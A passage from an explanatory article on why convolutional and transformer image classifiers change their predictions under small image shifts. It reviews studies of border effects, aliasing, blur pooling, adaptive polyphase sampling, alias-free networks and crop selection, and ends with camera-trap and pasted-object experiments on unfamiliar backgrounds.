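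For example, a filter applied to a single row of pixels might output, at each position, the value of the pixel to its right. A bright pixel at the right end of the row then produces a response one position to its left, inside the frame. A bright pixel at the left end would produce its response one position outside the frame, where the network computes nothing. The largest response is therefore high in the first case and zero in the second, and global pooling preserves this difference.

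Kayhan and van Gemert count how often each pixel contributes to the output. With a filter five pixels wide, a pixel in the middle of a row contributes to five output values. The outermost pixel contributes to only three with zero padding, and to one without padding. With circular padding or full convolution, every pixel contributes equally often. Circular padding takes the missing values from the opposite edge, and full convolution adds enough zero padding for every filter weight to pass over every pixel.

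The effect extends to objects far from the edge. Kayhan and van Gemert shrank ImageNet photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, placed them in the top left or bottom right of a black square, and added a wider and wider black border. BagNet-33, whose units each cover only 33 by 33 pixels of the image, could not tell the two positions apart once the photographs were far from the edge. ResNet-18 still could with a border of 128 pixels. In a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, no point is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the edge can influence the features anywhere in the picture. Filters trained on ImageNet carried information about position further inward than random filters did, although they had not been trained to locate anything.

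Another of their experiments tests whether a network will use position when it doesn't need to. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and contains a red and a green block on black. The class depends only on which block is on the left. In training, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it. The network had four convolutional layers and global max pooling, and the accuracies were:

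| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The first two networks learned the position shortcut and would have ranked best of the four on an i.i.d. test. The other two had to use the order of the colours, and did equally well in both arrangements. Despite these equal averages, individual predictions might still change after a one-pixel shift, because these networks also used a stride of 2 in three of their layers.

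Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found the same cause independently. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained one small extra layer to predict a horizontal position map from their feature maps. The map's values rise steadily from one side of the image to the other. On natural photographs, the correlation between the predicted and the true map was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, but 0.012 when the extra layer worked directly on the pixels. On plain white images, the two networks' correlations were even higher, at 0.873 and 0.994, so the position information can't have come from the content of the pictures. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.101 for the first block of layers to 0.657 for the last.

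Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered its correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. Islam and colleagues kept the weights learned with padding, so part of this drop may come from running the filters under conditions they were not trained for. A later paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes that a network cannot encode position without padding. This seems to contradict Kayhan and van Gemert, whose unpadded network relied on position the most.

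The difference between the tasks probably explains the conflict. On a plain white image, an unpadded filter gives the same response everywhere, so an extra layer cannot infer position from it. But an isolated object near the edge of an unpadded image contributes to fewer filter responses than one in the middle, and a classifier can use that difference. Removing the padding therefore eliminates the border's effect in the first task but strengthens it in the second.

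Global average pooling reduces each map to a single number, but *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) shows that position information from the border survives in the pattern of these numbers across the maps. If one filter responds mostly near the top and another mostly near the bottom, their averages indicate where the object is. The experiments compared networks with and without shuffling the order of these averages. Recovering position depended on the order much more than recognising the object did.

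Borders seem to contribute less than subsampling to the one-pixel problem. Kayhan and van Gemert trained four ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how often each network gave the same label to two random diagonal shifts of an image, of up to 64 pixels. Full convolution raised this consistency by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the network, but 8 to 12 per cent of the pairs still received different labels.

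### Why random crops do not cure it

A network could in principle learn to avoid aliasing, but training does not require it to. If its filters responded mainly to slow waves, its features would be shiftable. Training on random crops should encourage this, since the crops are as likely to contain a given view of a dog as the same view shifted by one pixel. However, Azulay and Weiss argue that a network can reach zero training error by being invariant to shifts of the training images alone.

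That makes the network only partially invariant to shifts. A classifier that used only an image's power spectrum, meaning the strength of each wave regardless of where its peaks lie, would be fully invariant. How much partial invariance helps depends on how varied the training images are.

Azulay and Weiss ran a statistical test on the categories of ImageNet and found the dataset extremely biased in the position and size of its objects. They call this photographer's bias, because people who photograph a dog usually get close and point the camera at its face. They also marked the eyes by hand in the pictures of one class, the Tibetan terrier, and recorded their position and the distance between them. Almost all the pictures were close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. Random cropping shifts the face and often enlarges it, but it can't turn a close-up into a picture of a small, distant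 dog.

The failure rates fit this account, because predictions in the embedding and crop tests changed more often when the size or composition of a photograph was unlike that of the training images. Azulay and Weiss measured typicality using only the features of ResNet50, yet this measure predicted the failures of VGG16 and InceptionResNetV2 about as well as those of ResNet50. They attribute this to the training set that all three networks share.

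Near ties between the two highest scores do not fully explain why predictions for unusual images are more sensitive to shifts, although networks are usually less confident about such images. Confidence predicts sensitivity, but less well than typicality does. The top class's score also changes more, on average, for less typical images, which near ties alone would not produce.

Azulay and Weiss tested the effect of data augmentation by training versions of ResNet50 on CIFAR10. They trained one without augmentation, one on images randomly shrunk and shifted on a black background, and one on images randomly enlarged and cropped. Augmentation made predictions change less often, but mainly for transformations within the range used in training. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that the networks had learned a general rule about shifts.

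Augmentation looks more effective in other experiments. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares several networks on an enlarged version of MNIST and finds that augmentation mattered more for invariance than the choice of architecture. When Mouton and colleagues trained their MNIST networks on digits shifted by up to 8 pixels, the lowest cosine similarity was 0.97, far above the values without such training. But both studies trained and tested the networks on digits, and partial invariance is enough to do well on such a test.

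### Can a network learn invariance for new objects?

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained networks to recognise objects at a single position on a black canvas 224 pixels wide, then showed them the same objects elsewhere. VGG16, starting from random weights, learned handwritten letters at the left edge but recognised them across the whole canvas only 5 per cent of the time, against 3.8 per cent for guessing. When it was trained on ImageNet first, it reached 84 per cent. Letters look little like ImageNet photographs, so the network had carried some invariance over to unfamiliar objects.

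ImageNet was not essential, because VGG16 could also learn from letters placed at random positions all over the canvas. It was then trained on digits at one position only, and it recognised 96.8 per cent of them across the canvas. This goes against the strictest reading of Azulay and Weiss, in which a network gains nothing beyond the images it was trained on. But the two studies measured different things. Biscione and Bowers counted correct answers after large displacements, and a network can recognise most objects in most places while its prediction for some of them still changes when the image shifts by a single pixel.

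The transfer also depended on showing each letter across the whole canvas during training. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each, so the network received input from the whole canvas but each letter stayed within one area. The network then recognised letters only in their own areas and didn't generalise to digits in new places. When the training letters appeared everywhere except in the upper right quarter, recognition in that quarter was only partial.

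Further training can undo a network's learned invariance to shifts. Networks learned to classify images of three-dimensional objects in all positions with at least 95 per cent accuracy, but more training on the same objects at one position reduced their accuracy across the canvas to 79.56 per cent. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new learning overwrites the weights set by earlier learning. The same problem could arise when a network trained on varied photographs is adapted to pictures in which the object is always in the same place.

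## Which repairs make a classifier stable under shifts?

Several repairs make predictions more stable, and some guarantee exactly the same output under every cyclic shift by a whole number of pixels. None guarantees this for the realistic shifts that a turning camera produces. Removing the subsampling would eliminate the main cause of the instability but require much more computation. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, puts the extra computation for a small VGG network at 4 times in the second block of layers, rising to 256 times in the fifth. The practical repairs therefore keep the subsampling and change how the network does it, or change only the network's training or input.

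### Blurring before subsampling

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Early convolutional networks did this crudely, because average pooling with a stride is a blur followed by subsampling. Designers later switched to max pooling, which gave better accuracy, and treated the two kinds of pooling as alternatives.

Zhang's repair combines them. Max pooling with a stride of two takes the largest value in a small window at every position, then discards every second result. The first step is equivariant, so the blur only has to come between the two steps. In the example below, the row has cyclic edges, the window covers two neighbouring values, and the blur replaces each value with an average of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour, weighted 1:2:1.

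| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger value of each neighbouring pair | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Without blur, every second value | 0 1 0 1 (sum 2) | 1 1 1 1 (sum 4) |
| With blur, every second value | .5 1 .5 1 (sum 3) | .75 .75 .75 .75 (sum 3) |

Ordinary max pooling doubles the sum of the outputs after a one-step shift. With the blur, the individual outputs still change, but their sum stays the same, and so does the result of global average pooling. The method also works for strided convolutions. The network runs the convolution with a stride of one, applies the ReLU, and then blurs and subsamples.

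Zhang retrained standard ImageNet networks with blur filters of two, three or five values. The five-value filter, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, most increased consistency, the share of cases in which two random shifts of the same image get the same label.

| Network | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, with blur | Consistency, unmodified | Consistency, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55% | 56.58% | 78.18% | 82.51% |
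| ResNet18 | 69.74% | 71.38% | 85.11% | 88.25% |
| ResNet50 | 76.16% | 77.04% | 89.20% | 91.31% |
| MobileNetv2 | 71.88% | 72.50% | 86.50% | 87.79% |

The rise in accuracy was unexpected because a blur discards information. With the blur, ResNet50's average error on images with added noise, fog, compression and similar damage also fell, from 60.6 to 58.1 per cent. For comparison, doubling the number of layers, from ResNet50 to ResNet101, raised consistency by only 0.6 percentage points.

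Even so, the blur removed only about a fifth of ResNet50's inconsistent pairs on ImageNet. It helped far more on CIFAR10, where a seven-value blur raised a VGG network's consistency from 88.1 to 98.1 per cent when the network was trained without shifted images. When training included shifted images, the blur raised consistency from 96.6 to 98.8 per cent but lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 93.2 per cent. The blur probably helped more on CIFAR10 partly because the tests differed. Zhang used cyclic shifts and circular padding on CIFAR10, which exclude border effects, but moved a crop window on ImageNet. The ImageNet ResNets also kept one unblurred stride, in their first convolution, because running that layer at full resolution would have taken too much computation.

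The blur adds no weights to the network and little running time; the seven-value version slowed the CIFAR10 network by 12.3 per cent. Zhang also let training adjust the blur, starting from the fixed weights. Accuracy held, but consistency fell from 98.4 to 97.3 per cent for the five-value version, because training did not reward keeping the blur strong.

### How a ReLU undoes the blur

Equal sums are enough if global pooling comes next, but a deep network usually has more layers before the pooling. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.8 from the blurred values in the example and applies a ReLU. The row .5, 1, .5, 1 becomes 0, .2, 0, .2, with a sum of 0.4. The row of four .75s becomes all zeros. The shift changes the output again, even though the blurred rows had equal sums.

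Azulay and Weiss illustrate this objection with the rows 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. They give the sums after the ReLU as 0 and 6, but subtracting the threshold of 5 and then applying an ordinary ReLU gives 0 and 1. Their conclusion still holds because the sums differ either way.

A stronger blur does not solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss found a similar counterexample with an ideal filter, which removes every frequency too high for the coarser grid and leaves the others unchanged. The two subsampled rows then sample the same smooth curve at different points. A threshold cuts the samples off at a fixed height, so how much of each row remains depends on where the samples were taken.

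They also tested Zhang's ImageNet networks with their own protocols. When they embedded a small photograph in a black canvas, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction about 15 per cent of the time, compared with up to 30 per cent for unmodified networks. With shifted crops, the blurred networks were nearly invariant for images that resembled the training set, but their predictions changed 20 per cent of the time for the least typical images. Blurring therefore helps with unfamiliar images but does not produce the full translation invariance that people once expected of convolution.

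### Choosing the grid by its contents

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, start from the fact that a layer can subsample by two on more than one grid. In a single row, it can keep the values at either the even or the odd positions. An image has four possible grids, because rows and columns each offer two choices. Engineers call the four resulting smaller images polyphase components. A standard layer always keeps the same one, whatever the image contains.

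A one-pixel shift moves the contents of each grid onto another grid. In the example above, the row of larger values, 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, splits into 0, 1, 0, 1 on one grid and 1, 1, 1, 1 on the other. After the shift, the two sets have swapped grids, so a standard layer outputs the other set.

Chaman and Dokmanić propose adaptive polyphase sampling, which computes the norm of each component (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and keeps the component with the largest norm. In the example, the norms are 1.41 and 2, so the layer keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift. The layer must choose one grid for all the channels of a feature map. In a ResNet, the main path and the shortcut that runs alongside it must also use the same grid.

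Adaptive sampling outputs the same values for an image and its shifted copy, though possibly in shifted positions, and any operation applied to each value separately, such as a ReLU, preserves this. With circular padding and global average pooling, the whole network is therefore exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, even before training. Blurring instead produces two rows with equal sums but different values, so a ReLU can change their sums by different amounts. Since adaptive sampling achieves invariance without blurring, aliasing alone does not rule it out.

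On ImageNet, with cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels, adaptive sampling raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 from 80.39 to 100 per cent, while the five-value blur raised it to 87.88 per cent. Adaptive sampling also raised accuracy from 64.88 to 67.05 per cent. When Chaman and Dokmanić combined it with a blur, a few of the 50,000 images had two components with exactly the same norm, and consistency fell to 99.98 per cent in the worst case.

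None of these networks had been trained on shifted images. On CIFAR10, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with random shifts was about as accurate as one with adaptive sampling (94.33 against 94.61 per cent), and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained the same way was slightly more accurate than its adaptive counterpart. Adaptive sampling therefore seems to improve accuracy about as much as data augmentation does, but it improves consistency more.

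The difference is clearest for unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR10 test images upside down, consistency fell to 84.94 per cent for the network trained on shifted images and 89.21 per cent for the one with blurring, but stayed at 100 per cent with adaptive sampling. The network with adaptive sampling gave the same answer wherever the object was, but only 44.79 per cent of its answers on the upside-down images were correct.

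Computing the norms increased the time for a forward pass on one ImageNet-sized picture from 8.15 to 11.88 milliseconds, or by nearly half. The guarantee requires feature maps of even size, because a cyclic shift of an odd-sized map does not simply exchange the grids. Consistency was 98.13 per cent on CIFAR10 images cropped to 30 by 30 pixels, which produce odd-sized maps inside the network.

### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

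Camera movement can shift an image by a fraction of a pixel. After a half-pixel shift, the sensor records values between the old ones, so none of the four grids that adaptive sampling chooses from contains the earlier values.

Alias-free networks treat a row of values as readings of a smooth curve that contains no waves too fast for the grid. A shift by any distance, whole or fractional, means reading the same curve at other points. Each layer has to transform the curve without creating waves that the grid cannot represent. Convolution does so by itself, and before subsampling the network removes the fast waves with a nearly ideal filter. The nonlinear steps need more care:

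1. Upsample the feature map, which means computing the values in between from the smooth curve.
2. Apply the nonlinear function on this finer grid.
3. Remove the waves that are too fast for the original grid.
4. Return to the original grid.

The rows 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, 0.5, −1 show why the finer grid matters. They are readings of one wave, taken half a step apart, and both add up to zero. If a layer cubes every value, the sums become 0.75 and −0.75. On a grid that contains all six readings, the cubes add up to zero wherever the wave is, because that grid is fine enough for the faster wave that cubing creates. (Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that such powers keep the sums equal even without a finer grid. That is true of squares, which add up to 1.5 in both rows, but this example contradicts it for cubes.)

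How much finer the grid must be depends on the activation function. A polynomial of degree three can at most triple the highest frequency, so a fixed amount of upsampling is enough. A ReLU puts a sharp corner into the curve, which adds frequencies with no upper limit, so no finite amount of upsampling is enough. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) therefore replaces the activation functions of a ConvNeXt network with polynomials, which makes the network invariant to fractional as well as whole-pixel cyclic shifts. Its reported ImageNet accuracy is 82.11 per cent.

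Michaeli and Soudry extended the approach to vision transformers in October 2025. Standard attention compares every patch with every other patch and uses a softmax to turn the results into weights. This operation is not equivariant to shifts smaller than a patch. Their Alias-Free ViT builds on XCiT, which instead compares features by multiplying the values of two features at each patch and adding the products. If the features are 1, 2, 0 and 0, 3, 1 across three patches, the total is 6. After a cyclic shift they are 0, 1, 2 and 1, 0, 3, and the total is still 6. The weights therefore don't depend on the image's position, and the output shifts with the input.

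Several other parts of the transformer also had to change. Cutting an image into patches of 16 pixels in one step would require a filter that removes nearly all fine detail, so the network shrinks the image in several smaller steps with a milder filter before each. Michaeli and Soudry also dropped the positional encoding, a set of numbers that marks each patch's place in the image, which slightly improved accuracy in a separate test. Polynomial activation functions worked badly here, lowering accuracy from 70.4 to 65.8 per cent in the small "nano" version. The final network keeps GELU, a standard smooth activation function, on the finer grid, and its invariance is only approximate.

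The results for the larger version on ImageNet, all under cyclic shifts, were these:

| XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift | Accuracy under the worst half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
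| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The worst-case columns cover shifts of up to 6 pixels in whole steps and up to 3 pixels in half steps. Adaptive sampling has the exact guarantee for whole-pixel shifts but loses much of its advantage at half a pixel, whereas the alias-free network does almost equally well on both. However, the alias-free network takes seven times as long to train as the unmodified network on the same eight graphics cards. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the increase mainly to upsampling and downsampling with Fourier transforms, which current graphics hardware runs inefficiently. The gain in stability is considerable, but few people who train large models would accept such an increase in training time for it.

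### Why a guarantee for cyclic shifts does not cover realistic ones

A cyclic shift rearranges an image's pixels but keeps them all, with the same neighbours if the left and right edges count as adjacent. The proofs for adaptive sampling and for alias-free networks rely on this property. A realistic shift breaks it by removing a column of pixels and adding one that was not in the original image.

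Losing a single value can change what adaptive sampling keeps from the rest of the row. In the row 3 0 0 2 0 2 0 0, the even positions, counting from zero, hold 3, 0, 0, 0, and the odd ones hold 0, 2, 2, 0. The squares add up to 9 and 8, so the layer keeps the even set, whose sum is 3. After a cyclic shift to the left, the 3 re-enters on the right, and the layer still keeps the set containing it. If the camera turns instead, the 3 leaves the frame and a 0 enters. The layer then keeps 0, 2, 2, 0, whose sum is 4, so the output now includes the two 2s it previously left out, although their values have not changed.

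Differences at the border also spread inward, because each convolution mixes a value with its neighbours and so carries a changed column a little further into the image at every layer. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that this can destroy invariance even in a network that never subsamples. When they repeated their CIFAR10 tests with zero padding and randomly placed crops, the consistency of the ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling fell from 100 to 95.12 per cent. The unmodified network reached 90.81 per cent, the five-value blur, which does not guarantee invariance, reached 95.13 per cent, and the blur combined with adaptive sampling reached 96.25 per cent.

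No useful classifier could be perfectly invariant to realistic shifts. Suppose a window slides, one pixel at a time, from a photograph of a cat to a photograph of a dog beside it. If no step could change the label, the dog would be labeled "cat", and since any two pictures can be placed side by side, every image would get the same label. The label has to change somewhere along the way. It is reasonable to ask that it stay the same while the object is fully in view, but a method can achieve that only for most images.

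Networks built for cyclic shifts do come closer to this than ordinary ones. Shifman and Weiss tested the alias-free ConvNext with realistic one-pixel shifts on their 1,000 ImageNet images. At least one of the eight shifts changed the label for 2.7 per cent of the images, compared with 10.2 per cent for the ordinary ConvNext-T. The nearest image changed for 10.2 per cent, compared with 40.8 per cent. (The abstract of *Lost in Translation* reports that models built for cyclic shifts can be fooled 11 per cent of the time, which again refers to the nearest image and not to the label.)

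The Alias-Free ViT showed a similar benefit. Michaeli and Soudry measured its accuracy under the worst realistic shift of up to 6 pixels, and separately under shifts by sixths of a pixel. In both tests the model was more accurate than the unmodified XCiT, the version with adaptive sampling, and three other transformers, CvT, Swin and ViT-Base. No mathematical guarantee covers these tests, but a network whose inner layers respond smoothly to movement also seems to be less sensitive to a changed border.

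### Training on the worst copy, and voting

The repairs described so far require a new architecture and a new training run. Engstrom and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the training. Adding random shifts and rotations to the training images largely solved the problem on MNIST, but on CIFAR10 and ImageNet it helped very little when they searched for each image's worst transformation. Most images are misclassified in only a few positions, and random shifts and rotations seldom produce those positions during training.

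Their alternative draws ten random combinations of shift and rotation each time an image comes up in training, runs the network on all ten copies, and adjusts the weights using only the copy with the largest error. This approximates training against the worst case. An exact version would search the whole grid for every image, which could multiply the training time by 100 or 1,000. Trying ten copies multiplies it by about six, because nine of the ten need only the forward pass, which takes less computation than a full training step.

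The other measure applies after training and works with any classifier. It makes several randomly transformed copies of the test image, with shifts of up to 5 per cent of the image size and rotations of up to 15 degrees, classifies each, and outputs the most common label. This helps because few positions produce a wrong label. If each of ten copies independently had a one-in-five chance of a wrong label, six or more would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because all the copies start from the position the attacker chose, so the real benefit is smaller. The network must also run once for each copy.

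The best ImageNet model that Engstrom and colleagues obtained with these methods classified 56 per cent of the images correctly under their strongest attack, compared with 34 per cent for an ordinary network trained with extra random shifts and rotations. The attack combines shifts with rotations of up to 30 degrees, so these figures show little about how much the methods help against shifts alone. For 44 per cent of the images, the grid still contained a transformation that led the best model to a wrong answer, although it would have misclassified some of those images without any attack.

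### Selecting one crop by a fixed score

Shifman and Weiss's method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, changes neither the architecture nor the weights. It scores every possible crop of a certain size and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. The score depends only on the pixels inside the crop. If the camera turns slightly, the winning crop is usually still in the image, shifted by a pixel, with the same score. The classifier then receives exactly the same input as before.

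The score does not have to be related to the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after a division, so the winning crop is effectively arbitrary but always the same for the same pixels. The other version uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to large blobs that stand out from their surroundings. In both versions, the winning crop must also score higher than its eight neighbours and must not lie at the edge of the range.

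The selection fails only if the winner leaves the frame or a newly arrived crop beats it. Shifman and Weiss calculate how often this can happen, assuming that every crop is equally likely to have the highest score. Let the image be n pixels wide and the crop k pixels, let m = n − k + 1 be the number of crop positions in each direction, and let Δ be the largest allowed shift. Then

chance that some shift changes the prediction ≤ 1 − ((m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ))²

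They used images of 224 pixels and crops of 140, so m, the number of crop positions along each side, is 85. For shifts of one pixel, the image and its shifted versions contain 87 × 87 different crops, of which 83 × 83 occur in every version. If the highest-scoring crop is one of these, it remains the highest-scoring crop after any such shift. The probability of this is 6,889 / 7,569, or 91.02 per cent, and it holds for realistic shifts and for any classifier. The guarantee falls quickly as the shift grows, to 42.31 per cent at 9 pixels.

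Measured stability is higher because a good classifier often gives the same label to two different crops. The table shows adversarial robustness, with crops selected by the random score.

| Model | Accuracy | Label, shifts up to 1 pixel | Label, shifts up to 9 pixels | Nearest image, shifts up to 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-T | 78.29% | 89.79% | 75.18% | 59.16% |
| Alias-free ConvNext | 74.91% | 97.28% | 87.67% | 89.77% |
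| ConvNext-T with crop selection | 73.31% | 97.70% | 82.63% | 93.47% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 93.45% | 84.16% | 62.42% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.66% | 98.68% | 89.88% | 94.73% |

Shifman and Weiss summarise their result as less than 5 per cent of images fooled, with an accuracy loss of about one point. The fooling figure refers to changes in DINOv2's nearest image, which occurred for 5.3 per cent of images with the random score and 4.9 per cent with the Mexican hat. Accuracy fell by 1.5 and 1.7 points respectively. Changes in the label are more relevant to a classifier, and the share of images whose label a one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.55 to about 1.3 per cent.

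The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model. ConvNext-T lost five points, probably because it copes less well than DINOv2 with a crop that contains only about two fifths of the picture. For shifts of up to 9 pixels, the labels of ConvNext-T with crop selection were also less stable than those of the alias-free ConvNext. A larger crop would preserve more accuracy. Shifman and Weiss note that classifiers are ordinarily given a 224-pixel crop of a 256-pixel image, and they expect no loss if their score picked that crop. But m would then be only 33, and by their formula the guarantee for one-pixel shifts would drop to 78 per cent.

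The method becomes exact for cyclic shifts if crops may wrap around the image's edges, because every shifted copy then contains the same set of crops and the method always selects the same one. With this change, DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.93 per cent on the full ImageNet validation set with 100 per cent consistency, compared with about 84.1 per cent without it and 82.11 per cent for the alias-free ConvNext. The method needed no retraining, only a score for each crop. But it handles only whole-pixel shifts, because a half-pixel shift changes every pixel value and therefore every score. Shifman and Weiss believe that upsampling the image before scoring the crops could extend the method to fractional shifts, but they did not try it.

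## What happens when an object appears in an unfamiliar place?

A classifier that gives the same answer wherever a cow stands in the frame can still fail to recognise the cow on a beach. Beery and colleagues measured this weakness with pictures from wildlife cameras. Their classifier made more than twice as many errors at locations with no training images as at locations with them. The new backgrounds were probably only one reason for the increase.

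### From cows to camera traps

The cow photographs that ClarifAI tagged illustrate the problem but aren't part of the experiment, and three pictures are too few to estimate an error rate. Besides the pasture and beach photographs, a third showed cattle in an unusual setting, and its top five tags, like those for the beach photograph, left out "cow". Unlike a classifier that must choose one class, a tagging service returns many tags, each with its own confidence. "Water" and "beach" were correct tags, and "cow" may have been further down the list.

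The experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that biologists set up to take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. The background at each location hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and sorted the animals into 15 classes, some for single species, such as coyotes, and others for broader groups, such as birds. They chose locations within one region so that the same kinds of animals would appear against different backgrounds.

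The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. It was then trained on pictures taken on even days at ten of the locations. One test used pictures taken on odd days at those same locations, and another used pictures from nine new locations. Pictures from the last location helped to decide when to stop training.

Beery and colleagues tested it on whole images and on crops that contained little more than the animal. Paid online workers had drawn the boxes for the crops, so the crops did not depend on software that might itself fail at a new location. The top-1 errors, with empty pictures left out, were these:

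| Input | Known locations | New locations | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Cropped animal, any correct frame counts | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

The last row uses the fact that the cameras take up to five pictures in a burst. It counts a burst as correct if the classifier names the animal correctly in at least one of them, which is a generous standard. (A sentence in the paper gives the increase in this row as 92 per cent, but in the paper's own table that figure belongs to whole images.)

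### How much of the gap comes from the background?

Cropping halved the gap between the error rates at known and new locations, from 22 to 11 percentage points. But errors at known locations fell by an even larger proportion, so the classifier still made more than twice as many errors at new locations. This suggests that the background alone did not cause the extra errors. If it had, cropping should have brought the two rates close together.

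A rectangular crop leaves some ground and vegetation around the animal, which may account for part of the remaining gap. A new location also brings a different camera, lighting, angle and distance. At night, some cameras used infrared and others used a white flash. Beery and colleagues show one failure in which the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84. Lighting, camera and viewpoint must therefore matter too, although the experiment can't separate their effects.

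According to *GreenCrossingAI* (2025), which describes image-processing software for environmental research groups, Vyskočil and colleagues later halved the error at new locations by removing background information. This reduction is useful in practice and seems to favour the background explanation, but it doesn't show that the background caused the gap unless the error at known locations fell by a smaller proportion. In the 2018 experiment, cropping reduced the error at new locations by about the same proportion, yet the relative gap remained.

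The design also made the test at known locations rather easy. Pictures from neighbouring days share the season and the vegetation, and perhaps often the same individual animals. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because splitting the pictures at a single date had introduced seasonal changes that made the comparison harder to interpret. The 19 per cent error is therefore probably too low for a classifier used at the same locations in another season.

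The nine new locations may also be harder in themselves. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tested CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on images and their captions, on animals cropped from the same dataset. CLIP was right for 39.14 per cent of the animals at the locations that Beery and colleagues had used for training, and for 34.67 per cent at the other nine. The 2018 training split can't explain this difference, because Santamaria and colleagues did not train CLIP on pictures from any of the 20 locations. The difference is less than half the 11-point gap that Beery and colleagues found for crops, but it suggests that novelty does not explain all of that gap.

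Adding training images from the same locations hardly improved accuracy at new ones. In a supplementary test on cropped images, accuracy at new locations was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the training images, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected the gap in accuracy between familiar and new locations to narrow with many more than ten.

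They also estimated that a class needed 10,000 training images to reach the same error at new locations as it reached with 500 at known ones. They based this estimate on straight lines fitted to the error rates of the separate classes. It is rough, because the lines accounted for only about a quarter of the variation on average.

At new locations, performance dropped much less for finding animals than for naming them. Beery and colleagues trained detectors, which draw boxes around animals, and scored them by average precision, which falls when a detector misses animals or draws false boxes. One detector scored 77.10 per cent at known locations and 70.17 per cent at new ones. Its shortfall from a perfect score therefore grew by about 30 per cent, while the classifier's error on whole images grew by 115 per cent. When the detector could use its most confident box from each burst, its shortfall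 grew by only about 5 per cent.

### An elephant in a living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of a photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. The rest of the scene stayed fixed, whereas camera-trap pictures differ from one another in many ways at once.

The object detectors tested draw a box around every object they find and give each box a class and a confidence. A detector can therefore make mistakes about both the pasted object and the rest of the scene. The pictures came from Microsoft COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects, and the detectors were trained on the same collection.

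In five of the eleven positions that Rosenfeld and colleagues show, a leading object detector of the time missed the elephant, and in another it labelled the elephant "chair". Its output also changed for objects that the elephant did not touch. In some positions it no longer detected a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch. These examples are striking, but Rosenfeld and colleagues chose which ones to print.

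To find out how common such changes were, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes to boxes of the same class for the original picture and averaged the overlap between matched boxes. They counted a position as affected if this average fell below one half. The pasted object itself did not count against the score.

By this measure, the pasted object affected the detection of the original objects at 20.6 per cent of positions. Much of this happened because it blocked them from view. The rate was 6.7 per cent among positions where the pasted object covered no more than a fifth of any original object, and 4.5 per cent where it covered none of them. So an object can affect the detection of others without covering them, but this is much rarer than the living-room pictures suggest.

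Detectors can make errors even without an unusual pairing of object and scene. A detector that uses context might be expected to have trouble with an elephant in a living room, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects within a single picture, where every object belonged to the scene. Detection errors included labeling the foot of a copied cow near a television as a "remote" and part of a plant near a person's hand as a handbag or a cup. Context may still influence what the wrong label is.

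Pasting an object into a picture leaves abrupt edges around it that do not occur in ordinary photographs. Objects copied within one picture have the same edges, so that control does not rule out the edges as a cause of the changed predictions. The pasted object may also have the wrong size or lighting for its surroundings. Some of the changes in prediction as the object moves could come from subsampling, for which Rosenfeld and colleagues cite Azulay and Weiss.

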